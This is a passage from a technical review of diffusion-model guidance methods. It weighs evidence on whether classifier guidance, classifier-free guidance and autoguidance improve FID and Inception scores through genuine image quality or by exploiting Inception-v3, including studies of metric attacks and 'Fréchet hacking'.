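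Kawar and colleagues go further and argue that a robust classifier's gradients can't be adversarial to the metrics as an ordinary classifier's might be. This claim is too strong, at least for the Inception score, because Santurkar and colleagues reached a very high score with a robust classifier and almost no generative model. Robust gradients also transfer well to other networks, so they may still affect Inception-v3 in ways people don't see. Visible features of a class can make an image more typical without making it more convincing, so the result doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

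Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same class label and starting noise, but one was guided by the robust classifier and the other by the ordinary one. Asked which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", people chose the robust classifier's in 40.4 per cent of 5,018 answers, the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 per cent, and neither in the rest. When each pair was decided by majority, the robust classifier won 61.5 per cent of pairs and lost 31.5 per cent.

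People therefore noticed a difference even though FID changed by only 0.12. That suggests some of the ordinary gradient's effect goes into things people don't value, but the comparison is confounded. The robust set had higher precision and lower recall, so raters may have preferred its images because they traded more diversity for fidelity. The question also combined realism with fit to the label. Both images in each pair came from guided sampling, so the survey can't show whether guidance itself made the pictures better.

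### Retouching finished images

Guided sampling mixes the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model's own updates, which makes it hard to tell what the gradient does alone. In *BIGRoC*, Ganz and Elad (2021) isolated the gradient's effect by applying it to finished images, with no diffusion model updates afterwards. They moved each image a few steps along a classifier's gradient towards the image's class and limited the total change. This is formally a targeted adversarial attack, except that the target is the class the image should already show.

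They applied it to 50,000 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided images at 128 × 128, using three different classifiers.

| Classifier used for retouching | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.19 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol's guiding classifier | 2.77 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 2.53 |

Retouching images with the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient raised FID. This is the most revealing case because that network was trained on the same labels as Inception-v3, and its gradient is the kind that produces classic adversarial examples. If raising one ImageNet classifier's confidence with faint patterns were enough to lower FID, this retouching should have lowered it.

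The guiding classifier's result is harder to interpret. Kawar and colleagues had found that its gradient was noisier than a robust classifier's on images without noise, yet following it here lowered FID by a further 0.20. Some of that drop could be adversarial transfer. FID is worst with the ordinary classifier, better with the noise-trained one and best with the robust one, and their gradients become more visible to people in the same order. But Springer and colleagues found much the same order in how well attacks transfer to Inception-v3, so the ranking could reflect either visible changes or adversarial transfer. The size of the effect is more helpful, since 0.20 is about 7 per cent of the 2.94 by which guidance had already lowered FID.

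Retouching improved the Inception score much more than FID. With the robust classifier, the Inception score of BigGAN-deep's images rose from 146 to 226, while their FID only fell from 6.02 to 5.71. Santurkar and colleagues' images had shown a similar split between the two scores.

To test the robust retouching, Ganz and Elad showed raters 100 guided images beside the retouched versions and asked which looked better. Raters chose the retouched image in 56 per cent of 1,038 answers and the original in 19 per cent. The retouched images had sharper edges and more contrast, and raters may have preferred them for that reason even if the objects looked no more convincing.

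The adversarial explanation remains possible because of another result. On CIFAR-10, Ganz and Elad retouched images from WGAN-GP, an older and much weaker GAN. Even a classifier without adversarial training lowered their FID, from 22.32 to 19.71, and a robust one lowered it to 15.87. So an ordinary classifier's gradient can move images closer to real ones in Inception-v3's features when they start far away, and can move them further away when they start close. The ImageNet images in the three-way comparison had already been guided, which left little for a classifier to correct. The comparison did not include unguided diffusion images, whose FID of 5.91 puts them between those two cases.

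## Does the gain remain when no classifier is used?

Guiding with a robust classifier changes the gradient that steers an image, but that gradient still comes from a classifier. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier, and their guidance method still cut FID by two thirds and nearly doubled the Inception score. If guidance improved these scores only because it follows classifier gradients, their method should have left both roughly unchanged.

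### How classifier-free guidance works

Classifier-free guidance needs two predictions of the noise in a noisy image z. One is ε(z,c), from a model that knows the class c, and the other is ε(z), from a model that doesn't. Ho and Salimans trained a single network to make both:

1. Draw a photograph and its class label.
2. With a fixed probability, replace the label with a blank one that stands for "no class".
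3. Add noise to the photograph and train the network to predict it, as in ordinary diffusion training.

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" compares networks trained with the label dropped for 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the images. Dropping 10 or 20 per cent of the labels worked about equally well and dropping 50 per cent was worse, so the network needs only a small part of its capacity for generating images without labels.

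At each sampling step, the network runs twice, once with the label and once with the blank. The sampler then uses this combination in place of the ordinary prediction:

(1 + w) ε(z,c) − w ε(z)

This is the same as ε(z,c) + w[ε(z,c) − ε(z)], so the rule starts from the prediction with the label and moves further from the one without it. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.5 for some pixel value with the label and 0.3 without it. The rule gives 0.56 at w = 0.3 and 1.3 at w = 4, which is far outside the range of the two predictions.

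Each noise prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture, because subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling leaves an image. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever the label changes in that estimate. If the label "corgi" makes the network predict larger ears and shorter legs, guidance makes the ears even larger and the legs even shorter.

### The scores without a classifier

Ho and Salimans used the same architecture and settings as Dhariwal and Nichol, who had tuned them for classifier guidance. The table shows Ho and Salimans' results on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

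| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

As with classifier guidance, FID first falls and then rises, while the Inception score keeps rising. (One sentence in the paper has FID falling throughout, which its own tables contradict.)

The gain is also similar in size. At this resolution, classifier guidance had lowered FID from 5.91 to 2.97. Classifier-free guidance started from a worse model and reached a better FID, but it runs the diffusion network twice per step. With 128 steps, which makes the compute roughly equal, its best FID was 3.02.

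At 64 × 64, the unguided model had an FID of 1.80. The best FID with guidance was 1.55, at w = 0.1. By w = 0.2, FID was worse than without guidance.

The Inception score of 421, reached without a classifier's gradient, means that Inception-v3 typically spreads its prediction over only about 2.4 classes. The score is well above the 331.9 of real training photographs at a higher resolution, but the same guidance strength makes FID three times as high as without guidance. An extreme Inception score therefore doesn't show that the sampler followed a classifier's gradient.

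### What this implies for classifier guidance

Ho and Salimans conclude that a purely generative model can improve both scores without attacking a classifier through its gradients. Their results support the narrower claim that classifier gradients aren't necessary for a gain of this size. They don't show that the gain from classifier guidance is free of adversarial effects, because two methods can reach the same FID for different reasons.

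The result still makes the adversarial explanation less plausible. Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both target the same density, p(x|c) p(c|x)ʷ, and improve FID by similar amounts. If classifier-free guidance does so without fooling Inception-v3, it would be a strange coincidence for classifier guidance to miss most of that improvement and make up nearly the same amount by fooling the network.

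This argument fails if classifier-free guidance is itself an adversarial attack on the classifiers behind the metrics. It also does not settle whether the metrics simply give better scores to images typical of their class, since classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both push images towards their class.

### The implicit classifier

Classifier-free guidance might still act as an adversarial attack on a classifier, because a pair of diffusion models, one trained with labels and one without, implicitly contains a classifier. The first models p(z|c), the distribution of noisy images z in class c, and the second models p(z), the distribution of all noisy images. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(c|z) that an image belongs to the class is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z). For example, with 1,000 equally common classes, a noisy image that is 20 times as probable among corgis as among all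 images has a 2 per cent probability of being a corgi. If both models were exact, the difference between their predictions would be proportional to the implicit classifier's gradient.

Ho and Salimans acknowledge this and reply that real models are not exact. The changes a gradient implies around any closed loop add up to zero, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended. An ordinary neural network's output need not have this property. The difference between two learned predictions is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, and Ho and Salimans infer that following it can't be a gradient-based attack on one.

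The reply's mathematics is right, but it doesn't settle the matter. A small step raises a classifier's log probability whenever it has a positive component along the gradient. If the gradient has length 1 and we add a sideways component of length 5, the new direction is mostly sideways, but a step along it still raises the log probability as much as a step along the gradient alone, to a first approximation.

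Guidance could exploit Inception-v3 without following its exact gradient. The guiding classifier's gradient also differs from Inception-v3's, and Springer and colleagues' attacks transferred from one network to another. Ho and Salimans's table shows that their classifier-free guidance raises the confidence of a classifier that took no part in sampling. It is unclear whether it does so through image features that people can see.

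A better defence is that faint patterns with no basis in real photographs should be rarer in classifier-free guidance than in a classifier's gradient, because the two networks are trained differently. Classifier training penalises wrong probabilities but not wrong slopes, as Sahu and colleagues showed with their rippled classifiers. A diffusion model outputs the slope itself, up to a known factor, so an error in the slope adds directly to the training loss.

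This protection weakens near the end of sampling. The predicted noise is the score multiplied by the noise's standard deviation, so when the standard deviation is 0.01, an error of 10 in the score changes the prediction by only 0.1. Guidance also multiplies the difference between two imperfect predictions by w.

Ho and Salimans also point out that the implicit classifier might have guided poorly, because earlier work had found that classifiers derived from generative models usually do worse than ones trained to classify. Experiments show that it guides well, but this doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

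### Pushing images away from decision boundaries

*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) compared classifier guidance with classifier-free guidance on data simple enough to plot. Each data point was a single number, near −1 for one class and near +1 for the other, so the boundary between the classes was at 0.

Stronger classifier guidance bent the sampling paths further away from 0. Zhao and Schwing got entirely different paths when they replaced a nonlinear classifier with a linear one and kept the starting noise and the diffusion model fixed. With the linear classifier at w = 1, a sizeable share of the samples for one class ended up in the other class. Classifier-free guidance also bent the paths away from 0, although it used no classifier.

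Zhao and Schwing conclude that both methods work by avoiding regions where classes are hard to tell apart, which a diffusion model also learns badly. This shared mechanism explains why both methods raise the Inception score. But their one-dimensional analysis can't show whether guidance visibly changes images, because a sample on a line can only move left or right and so can't contain a hidden pattern that changes a classifier's prediction without changing the content.

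They also question the derivation of classifier guidance, because their guided samples differed from those of an ordinary conditional model even at w = 1. They blame the assumption that the noising process is the same for every class. But in standard diffusion training the noise doesn't depend on the label, so the assumption holds by construction. Errors in the trained networks and the finite number of steps are more likely causes.

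On CIFAR-10, their classifier-free guidance made a strong diffusion model's FID much worse, raising it from 1.85 without guidance to 5.10 at w = 0.75 and 16.34 at w = 3. So guidance does not automatically lower FID, even though it makes the class clearer. However, they report no strength between 0 and 0.75 for this model, and the best strength for Ho and Salimans's 64 × 64 model was only 0.1.

### Guidance in the middle steps only

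If guidance adds adversarial patterns, those added in the last denoising steps would be the most likely to survive. Switching guidance off in those steps tests whether the gain depends on them. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) did this with classifier-free guidance in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, setting w to zero outside a chosen range of noise levels.

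They measured FID and the Fréchet distance computed from the features of DINOv2, a network trained without class labels. The table gives the best value of each on ImageNet at 512 × 512, with the best w in brackets. EDM2-S and EDM2-XXL are small and large versions of the leading diffusion model of the time, and DiT-XL/2 is an older model.

| Model | FID, all steps | FID, middle steps | DINOv2 distance, all steps | DINOv2 distance, middle steps |
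|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 (0.4) | 1.68 (1.1) | 52.32 (0.9) | 46.25 (2.2) |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 (0.2) | 1.40 (1.0) | 33.09 (0.7) | 29.16 (1.9) |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 (0.5) | 2.40 (1.5) | 51.97 (1.0) | 43.94 (3.0) |

The best FID for EDM2-XXL came from guiding only 6 of the 32 steps. Guidance at low noise levels, near the end of sampling, didn't help further. This is good evidence that the FID gain from classifier-free guidance doesn't come from patterns added in the last steps. These models also work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels, so guidance never adjusts pixels directly. However, this experiment didn't use a classifier, and a classifier's gradient could behave differently in the last steps.

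Early in sampling, when noise levels are high, guidance drew each class towards a few standard compositions and made FID worse. This conflicts with the theory of Pavasovic and colleagues, in which early guidance only determines the class sooner. Their theory fits the late steps better.

Most of the improvement over ordinary guidance came from more varied images. When measured with DINOv2's features, recall rose and precision hardly changed. Neither hidden class patterns nor a stronger preference for typical images would restore missing kinds of image, so this part of the FID gain is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the metric.

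### Guiding a model away from a weaker copy

Interval guidance still contrasts a class-conditional model with an unconditional one. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) removes that contrast too. Its method, autoguidance, extrapolates away from a smaller and less trained version of the same model. Both versions receive the same label, or neither receives one. For EDM2-S, the weaker version was one size smaller and was trained on a sixteenth as many images.

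The idea comes from their explanation of why classifier-free guidance improves images. Diffusion training heavily penalises a model for missing any training image, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken pictures. The unconditional model has a harder task, so it spreads its probability even more. Moving away from its prediction therefore both makes the sample match its class more strongly and pulls it back towards the region where real images lie. Moving away from the prediction of a weaker model with the same label should provide the second effect without most of the first.

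Autoguidance moves a sample towards higher values of p₁(x|c)/p₀(x|c), where p₁ is the better model's density and p₀ is the weaker model's. This ratio also defines an implicit classifier, but it distinguishes images by which of the two models they came from, not by class.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet at 512 × 512. For each metric, Karras and colleagues separately chose w and how to average each network's weights over training.

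| Model and guidance | FID | Best w | DINOv2 distance | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, none | 2.56 | – | 68.64 | – |
| EDM2-S, classifier-free | 2.23 | 0.40 | 52.32 | 0.90 |
| EDM2-S, autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.10 | 36.67 | 1.45 |
| EDM2-XXL, none | 1.91 | – | 42.84 | – |
| EDM2-XXL, classifier-free | 1.81 | 0.20 | 33.09 | 0.70 |
| EDM2-XXL, autoguidance | 1.25 | 1.05 | 24.18 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S without labels, none | 11.67 | – | 209.53 | – |
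| EDM2-S without labels, autoguidance | 3.86 | 1.85 | 90.39 | 1.90 |

For EDM2-S, contrasting classes lowered FID by 13 per cent, while contrasting a good model with a poor one lowered it by 48 per cent. So pushing samples towards the class is not the main way guidance can improve these models' FID.

In every case, the guidance strength that gives the best DINOv2 distance is higher than the one that gives the best FID. DINOv2 was trained without ImageNet labels, so if guidance worked mainly by exploiting Inception-v3, we would expect the reverse, with FID still improving at strengths where the DINOv2 distance had started to get worse.

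The networks in the last two rows received no labels, so guidance could not steer towards a requested class, yet FID still fell by two thirds. This shows that the gain doesn't require aiming at a class. It doesn't rule out that the images became more typical of one, because a weak model may blur classes together, and moving away from it could also make pictures easier to classify.

*Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) describes another method that needs no labels, and this one also needs no extra training. Adding it to autoguidance in an unconditional model lowered the DINOv2 distance by about 10 per cent but moderately worsened FID. Here too, guidance did not improve FID, which uses an ImageNet classifier, more than the other metric.

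Karras and colleagues also tested whether autoguidance corrects specific errors. They took a model with an FID of 2.56 and deliberately damaged it, mildly to make the main model and more severely to make the weaker one.

| Damage | FID, main model | FID, weaker model | FID with autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| Adding extra noise to the input | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

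Guidance brought FID back almost exactly to that of the undamaged model, but only when the poor model used for guidance exaggerated the main model's own faults. It didn't help at all when the two models had different kinds of damage, whereas a general trick for lowering FID should have worked with any poor model. The damage was artificial and FID was the only measure, but this is still some of the clearest evidence that guidance can lower FID by undoing real errors.

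A comparison in *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the class contrast is unnecessary for newer models. The paper reports FID under both kinds of guidance for four ImageNet models at 256 × 256, which have the same size and training length but generate images in different spaces.

| The model generates | No guidance | Classifier-free | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 20.37 | 4.17 | 4.02 |
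| Codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | 5.49 | 2.32 | 2.16 |
| Codes of a retrained Qwen autoencoder | 4.94 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| DINOv2 features | 2.09 | 1.98 | 1.70 |

Autoguidance gave the lower FID for three of the four. Except in the last row, the gaps between the two methods are small compared with the gain from either. Some of the classifier-free figures may be slightly too high because He and colleagues took some guided baselines from earlier papers without retuning them.

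### Unguided models that match guided ones

A low FID on ImageNet more or less required guidance in 2021, but it no longer does. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates DINOv2 features, along with a decoder that turns those features into pixels. The model, RAE, reached an FID of 1.51 without any guidance. The table compares RAE with earlier and later models at 256 × 256. RAEv2 is a successor, and the last RAEv2 row adds the training method of He and colleagues.

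| Model | FID, unguided | IS, unguided | FID, guided | IS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) | 10.94 | 101 | 4.59 | 187 |
| SiT-XL/2 (2024) | 8.61 | 132 | 2.06 | 270 |
| REPA (2025) | 5.78 | 158 | 1.29 | 306 |
| RAE (2025) | 1.51 | 243 | 1.13 | 263 |
| RAEv2 (2026) | 1.56 | 233 | 1.04 | 266 |
| RAEv2 with SWIFT (2026) | 1.15 | 242 | 0.99 | 265 |

Unguided RAE beats guided SiT-XL/2, and unguided RAEv2 with SWIFT beats guided REPA. The second margin is small, and Zheng and colleagues found that generating exactly 50 images per class, rather than drawing classes at random, lowers FID by about 0.1.

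The unguided Inception scores in the last three rows are close to 232, the score for real validation photographs. The guided scores of SiT-XL/2 and REPA are far higher. The newer models therefore reach a low FID without making their images much easier to classify than real ones.

These models still rely on pretrained networks, however. DINOv2 learned without labels, but a linear classifier on its features labels 84.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 8 per cent for the codes that SiT-XL/2 generates. RAE therefore works in a space that already separates the ImageNet classes, which may help it match Inception-v3's features. Its decoder's training loss also includes LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that usually relies on an ImageNet classifier. RAE's unguided score shows that a model can reach a low FID without guidance, but it doesn't rule out that FID favours class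 information.

The largest model in *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026), which generates pixels directly, had an FID of 2.22 and an Inception score of 237 without classifier-free guidance. That FID is about the same as SiT-XL/2's with guidance.

Some other results without classifier-free guidance still rely on a similar contrast. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) builds the contrast between labelled and unlabelled predictions into training and reaches an FID of 1.34 with ordinary sampling. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) reports an FID of 1.24, but its sampler extrapolates away from an intermediate output of the same network. These results don't show that a model can do without the contrast, though they are evidence about where it can be introduced.

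SWIFT also moves the contrast into training, but without contrasting classes. Ordinary training asks a network to recover the clean image x from a noisy one. He and colleagues first train a weaker network, freeze it, and then give the main network a shifted target:

x + 0.4 (x − the weaker network's guess)

He and colleagues train a network toward a target that lies beyond the real image, on the side opposite the weaker network's error. After training, they discard the weaker network and sample as usual. To test whether this makes a network more accurate, they trained small ones on mixtures of Gaussians, for which the exact answer is known. After correcting for the shifted target, they found that the average error in 16 dimensions was 12 to 17 per cent lower than with ordinary training. The test used no image classifier, so the improvement can't come from exploiting one, though they caution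 that a lower denoising error does not guarantee a better FID.

Training RAEv2 this way also reduced how much it benefited from guidance during sampling. The best guidance strength fell from 0.78 to 0.20, and the resulting drop in FID shrank from 0.52 to 0.16. The smaller drop alone is weak evidence, because FID was already near 1 and had little room to improve. The lower best strength is more informative, and suggests that much of the benefit of guidance for this model came from making up for errors left over from training.

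## How far FID and Inception score can move without better images

Guidance can exploit FID and the Inception score only if those metrics can improve without better images. Reweighting finished images showed that FID can improve this way to some extent. Other researchers have gone much further, using Inception-v3's gradients to adjust pixels or train generators to improve the scores.

### Noise that scores like photographs

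Barratt and Sharma reached a nearly perfect Inception score with meaningless images but did not attack FID. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) attacked both scores in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. They raised the Inception score much as Barratt and Sharma had, starting from random pixels. To lower FID, they paired each noise image with a real photograph and adjusted the noise for 100 steps to bring its 2,048 Inception features closer to the photograph's. They also altered real photographs to make them score badly while looking the same.

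| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |
| Photographs, each value changed by at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 473 | 2.88 | 7,929 |

The noise images still look like noise, but on ImageNet their Inception score is higher than the 101 of Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided model, and their FID is far below the 4.59 of the guided one. The FID comparison is biased in favor of the noise images, because Alfarra and colleagues computed their FID against the same photographs whose features they had copied.

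This attack exploits a flaw in the network, which gives each noise image nearly the same features as one particular photograph. The noise would look almost real under any statistic computed from those features, so replacing FID with a better formula that used the same features would not help.

Alfarra and colleagues therefore trained Inception on adversarial examples and computed the Fréchet distance from the features of this robust version. The attack that had raised ordinary FID to 7,929 raised the robust distance to only 4.5. When the attack was allowed to alter the images more, the changes that affected the robust distance began to look like parts of objects. This test covers only photographs altered to score badly, whereas guidance would have to exploit the network to make images score well.

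The robust distance also separated generated faces from real ones much more sharply. StyleGAN2's faces had an ordinary FID of 2.65 but a robust distance of 113.8. The two scales aren't comparable, but the robust distance between truncated and untruncated StyleGAN2 faces was only about 10. Alfarra and colleagues worked with GANs, so they did not use robust FID to check guidance. It would be a useful but incomplete check, because the robust network also learned the ImageNet classes and may still favour class-typical images.

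### Matching only the mean and covariance

FID depends only on the mean and covariance of image features, so an attacker doesn't need to copy the features of individual photographs. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started with 512 noise images at 64 × 64 pixels and adjusted them together until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images were unrecognisable, yet their FID was 24.7, while other real photographs scored 58.6 against the same set. On CIFAR-10, the optimised noise scored 31.1 and real photographs scored 76.0.

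The real photographs' FID of 58.6 is mostly sampling error, because the sample is so small. Two random sets of photographs never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and the difference grows as the sets shrink. With 512 images, the estimated covariance can cover at most 511 of the 2,048 feature dimensions. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 photographs, Chen found an FID of 24.3 between two real sets of 2,000 images and 1.99 between two sets of 25,000.

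The optimised noise avoids much of that error because Chen fitted it to the same photographs later used to score it, including their accidental peculiarities. The noise would presumably lose much of its advantage against a fresh set of photographs. So the experiment proves that unrecognisable images can match the statistics FID uses, but the gap between 24.7 and 58.6 does not apply to ordinary evaluations with 50,000 images.

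Chen's measure, ZID, did detect the noise. It compares two sets of images using the similarities between individual images' features, rather than only the features' mean and covariance. The optimised noise scored 17.2 and held-out photographs scored 0.86, where higher means further from the reference. ZID used the same Inception features as FID, so those features still contained information that distinguished the noise from photographs, and the FID formula discarded it.

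*MIND* describes a similar attack that leaves the image looking the same. It relies on a small set of artificial feature vectors with exactly the same mean and covariance as the real ones. For example, if two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances 3 and 1, four weighted points can match them. Two points lie at +2 and −2 along the first feature, with three quarters of the total weight split equally between them, and two lie at +2 and −2 along the second, with the other quarter split equally. The variances are then 4 × 3/4 = 3 and 4 × 1/4 = 1, even though there may be no real image with features like any of these points.

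For 2,048 features the recipe needs 4,096 points. The researchers took 4,096 copies of a single picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy so that its features moved towards one of the points. FID fell to 11.2 per cent of its starting value, although the copies still looked identical until the researchers amplified the changes a hundredfold. The metric that *MIND* proposes, which compares the features along many random directions without fitting Gaussians, fell less, to 31.1 per cent of its starting value.

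The percentage sounds more dramatic than it is because the attack started with one picture repeated 4,096 times. That set has no variety and therefore a very high FID, and about a ninth of that FID can still be poor. The attack does show that invisible changes can make FID register variety in a set that has none. Guidance reduces variety, so a hidden pattern could in principle conceal part of that loss.

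### Training a generator to lower FID

These attacks alter individual images, but training can also make a generator exploit the same weakness. Researchers had long considered FID impractical as a training objective because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator to lower the FID computed from a single batch of 1,024 images, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

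Their method, FD-loss, keeps a running estimate of the feature statistics and updates it a little with each batch:

1. Generate 50,000 images with an already trained generator, and record the average of their features and of the products of every pair of features. These averages give the mean and covariance.
2. Generate a batch of 1,024 images and compute the same averages for the batch.
3. Mix the two, with a weight of 0.999 on the running averages and 0.001 on the batch.
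4. Compute FID between the mixed statistics and the stored statistics of the real training images.
5. Change the generator's weights to lower this FID, treating the old running averages as constants, so that only the current batch contributes a gradient.
6. Keep the mixed statistics as the new running averages and return to step 2.

The estimate uses far more images than a single batch, but each step takes no more computation than one batch requires. Yang and colleagues tried this on pMF-B, which generates an image in a single pass instead of many denoising steps, and its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81.

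To find out how much of this improvement was specific to Inception-v3, they computed the Fréchet distance in six networks' feature spaces. The raw distances have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance for real validation photographs, which played no part in training the generator:

ratio = FD(generated, training images) / FD(validation images, training images)

Real validation photographs therefore have a ratio of 1 in every network. The six-network ratio is the plain average of the ratios for Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP2 and MAE. SigLIP2, like CLIP, learned from images and their captions, while MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images.

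Yang and colleagues call this average more robust than FID alone but no replacement for human judgement. It depends on which networks are included, and it still compares only means and covariances. Networks with high ratios also dominate it. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP2's ratio of 31.0 and CLIP's of 23.3 make up two thirds of the total, while Inception-v3's is 2.0. Their reading of a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as the validation images is too strong. The Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so twice the gap would give a ratio of 4, and a gap in a network's features may not match what people see.

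The table shows results for pMF-B trained on different networks' features. None of these runs trained on CLIP features, so the CLIP column is a held-out check.

| Features used in training | FID | Inception score | CLIP ratio | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 255 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 295 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 281 | 19.7 | 8.5 |
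| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 347 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 344 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 399 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1 | 1 |

Training on Inception-v3 improved the images somewhat. The ratio fell in all six networks, and Yang and colleagues thought the pictures looked better. But the ratio fell by 76 per cent in Inception-v3 and by only 10 to 38 per cent in the other five. Most of the drop in FID was therefore specific to Inception-v3, the network that supplied the gradient.

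FID and CLIP's ratio rank the five trained versions in exactly opposite orders. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled the original generator's FID but cut CLIP's ratio by more than half, and Yang and colleagues found that the resulting objects had better structure. SigLIP2 and CLIP both learned from captions, which probably exaggerates their agreement. But MAE did not learn from captions, and training on it also raised FID and lowered CLIP's ratio.

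The Inception score rose in every case, and it rose most when training used SigLIP2 instead of Inception-v3. A score of 399, far above that of real photographs, can therefore arise without using Inception-v3's gradient, as it did with strong classifier-free guidance.

Training on ConvNeXt-v2's features is the case most like guidance, because that network also learned the ImageNet labels. It halved FID without using Inception-v3, whereas training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse. We would expect this if FID rewards something that ImageNet classifiers share. But the ratios of all the other networks also fell, so at least part of the gain looks real. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to architecture, since ConvNeXt-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks and the other three are transformers. Their experiment can't separate the effects of labels and architecture.

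### When FID improves and other networks disagree

The result was much worse for JiT, another generator, which normally needs many denoising steps. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn it into a one-step generator. When the smallest version, JiT-B, was trained on Inception-v3 alone, its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-network ratio rose from 15.7 to 22.5. The ratio also rose for the two larger versions.

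The comparison is not quite fair, because the original JiT-B used 50 guided steps per image and the retrained one used a single step without guidance. That change could account for some of the increase in the ratio. But when Yang and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception-v3, SigLIP2 and MAE together, the resulting one-step model's ratio fell to 5.5, with an FID of 1.00. One-step generation alone therefore doesn't explain the higher ratio.

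Some of the networks agreed with FID more than others. For the largest version, JiT-H, training on Inception-v3 more than doubled MAE's ratio and raised SigLIP2's by 74 per cent, but it lowered ConvNeXt-v2's by 24 per cent and CLIP's by 5 per cent. In earlier work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, selecting images by FID also lowered the distance computed with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. An evaluator not used in training can still share the metric network's weakness if both learned the same labels.

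Yang and colleagues also pushed FID and the Inception score to extremes by optimising pMF-B for Inception-based scores at a hundred times the usual learning rate. The generator reached an Inception score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its six-network ratio rose to 50.7 and its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. They repeatedly saw variants whose images looked poor despite an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 and an Inception score between 500 and 900.

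Exploiting a classifier can improve both FID and Inception score, given access to Inception-v3 and the real images' statistics. This weakens one argument against the adversarial explanation. Santurkar and colleagues' gradient ascent had raised the Inception score but left FID poor, which suggested that exploiting a classifier can't improve both together. It is still unknown whether it can do so without that access.

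### Scoring better than real photographs

Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. Their score isn't zero because FID measures the distance to the training photographs, and any other set of 50,000 photographs differs from those a little, partly by chance. The best generators in Yang and colleagues' study reached 0.72, so their images are closer to the training photographs, as measured by FID, than the validation photographs are.

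Participants in a study by Yang and colleagues preferred real photographs to images from even their favourite generator, the largest pMF, despite its FID of 0.77 after training on the three networks together. The 17 participants saw pairs of 3 × 3 grids, with all the images in a pair from the same ImageNet class, and were asked which grid had the higher visual fidelity. The study collected 2,929 votes and split ties evenly.

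In the same study, participants preferred generators trained with FD-loss to the original versions in all three families tested. But those generators were trained on three networks, so the votes don't show whether people would like the result of training on Inception-v3 alone. Participants were asked only about fidelity, and a set of nine images reveals little about variety.

Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance lowered FID from 10.94 to 4.59. Both scores are above the 1.68 of real photographs, so the images had plenty of room to become more realistic. For SiT-XL/2 with REPA-E, guidance lowered FID from 1.69 to 1.12. That gain began almost exactly at the level of real photographs and took the score below it, where a lower FID no longer straightforwardly means more realistic images.

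### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) coined the term *Fréchet hacking* for cases where a generator keeps lowering a Fréchet distance in a fixed feature space while image quality, or the distance in other feature spaces, stagnates or gets worse. In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, with lower FID as the only aim. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern covered the images in visible fine-grained noise.

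In one respect, this result is more worrying for FID than the optimised noise images, because the attack was much more constrained. Alfarra and colleagues could adjust every pixel of every image separately. This attack used one pattern for all images in all classes, and it still lowered FID by 23 per cent while making every picture worse.

Gao and colleagues also tracked JiT-B as it trained on Inception-v3's features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4 per cent while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 per cent. Anyone monitoring only FID would have seen steady progress. The length of training therefore matters as well as the training objective.

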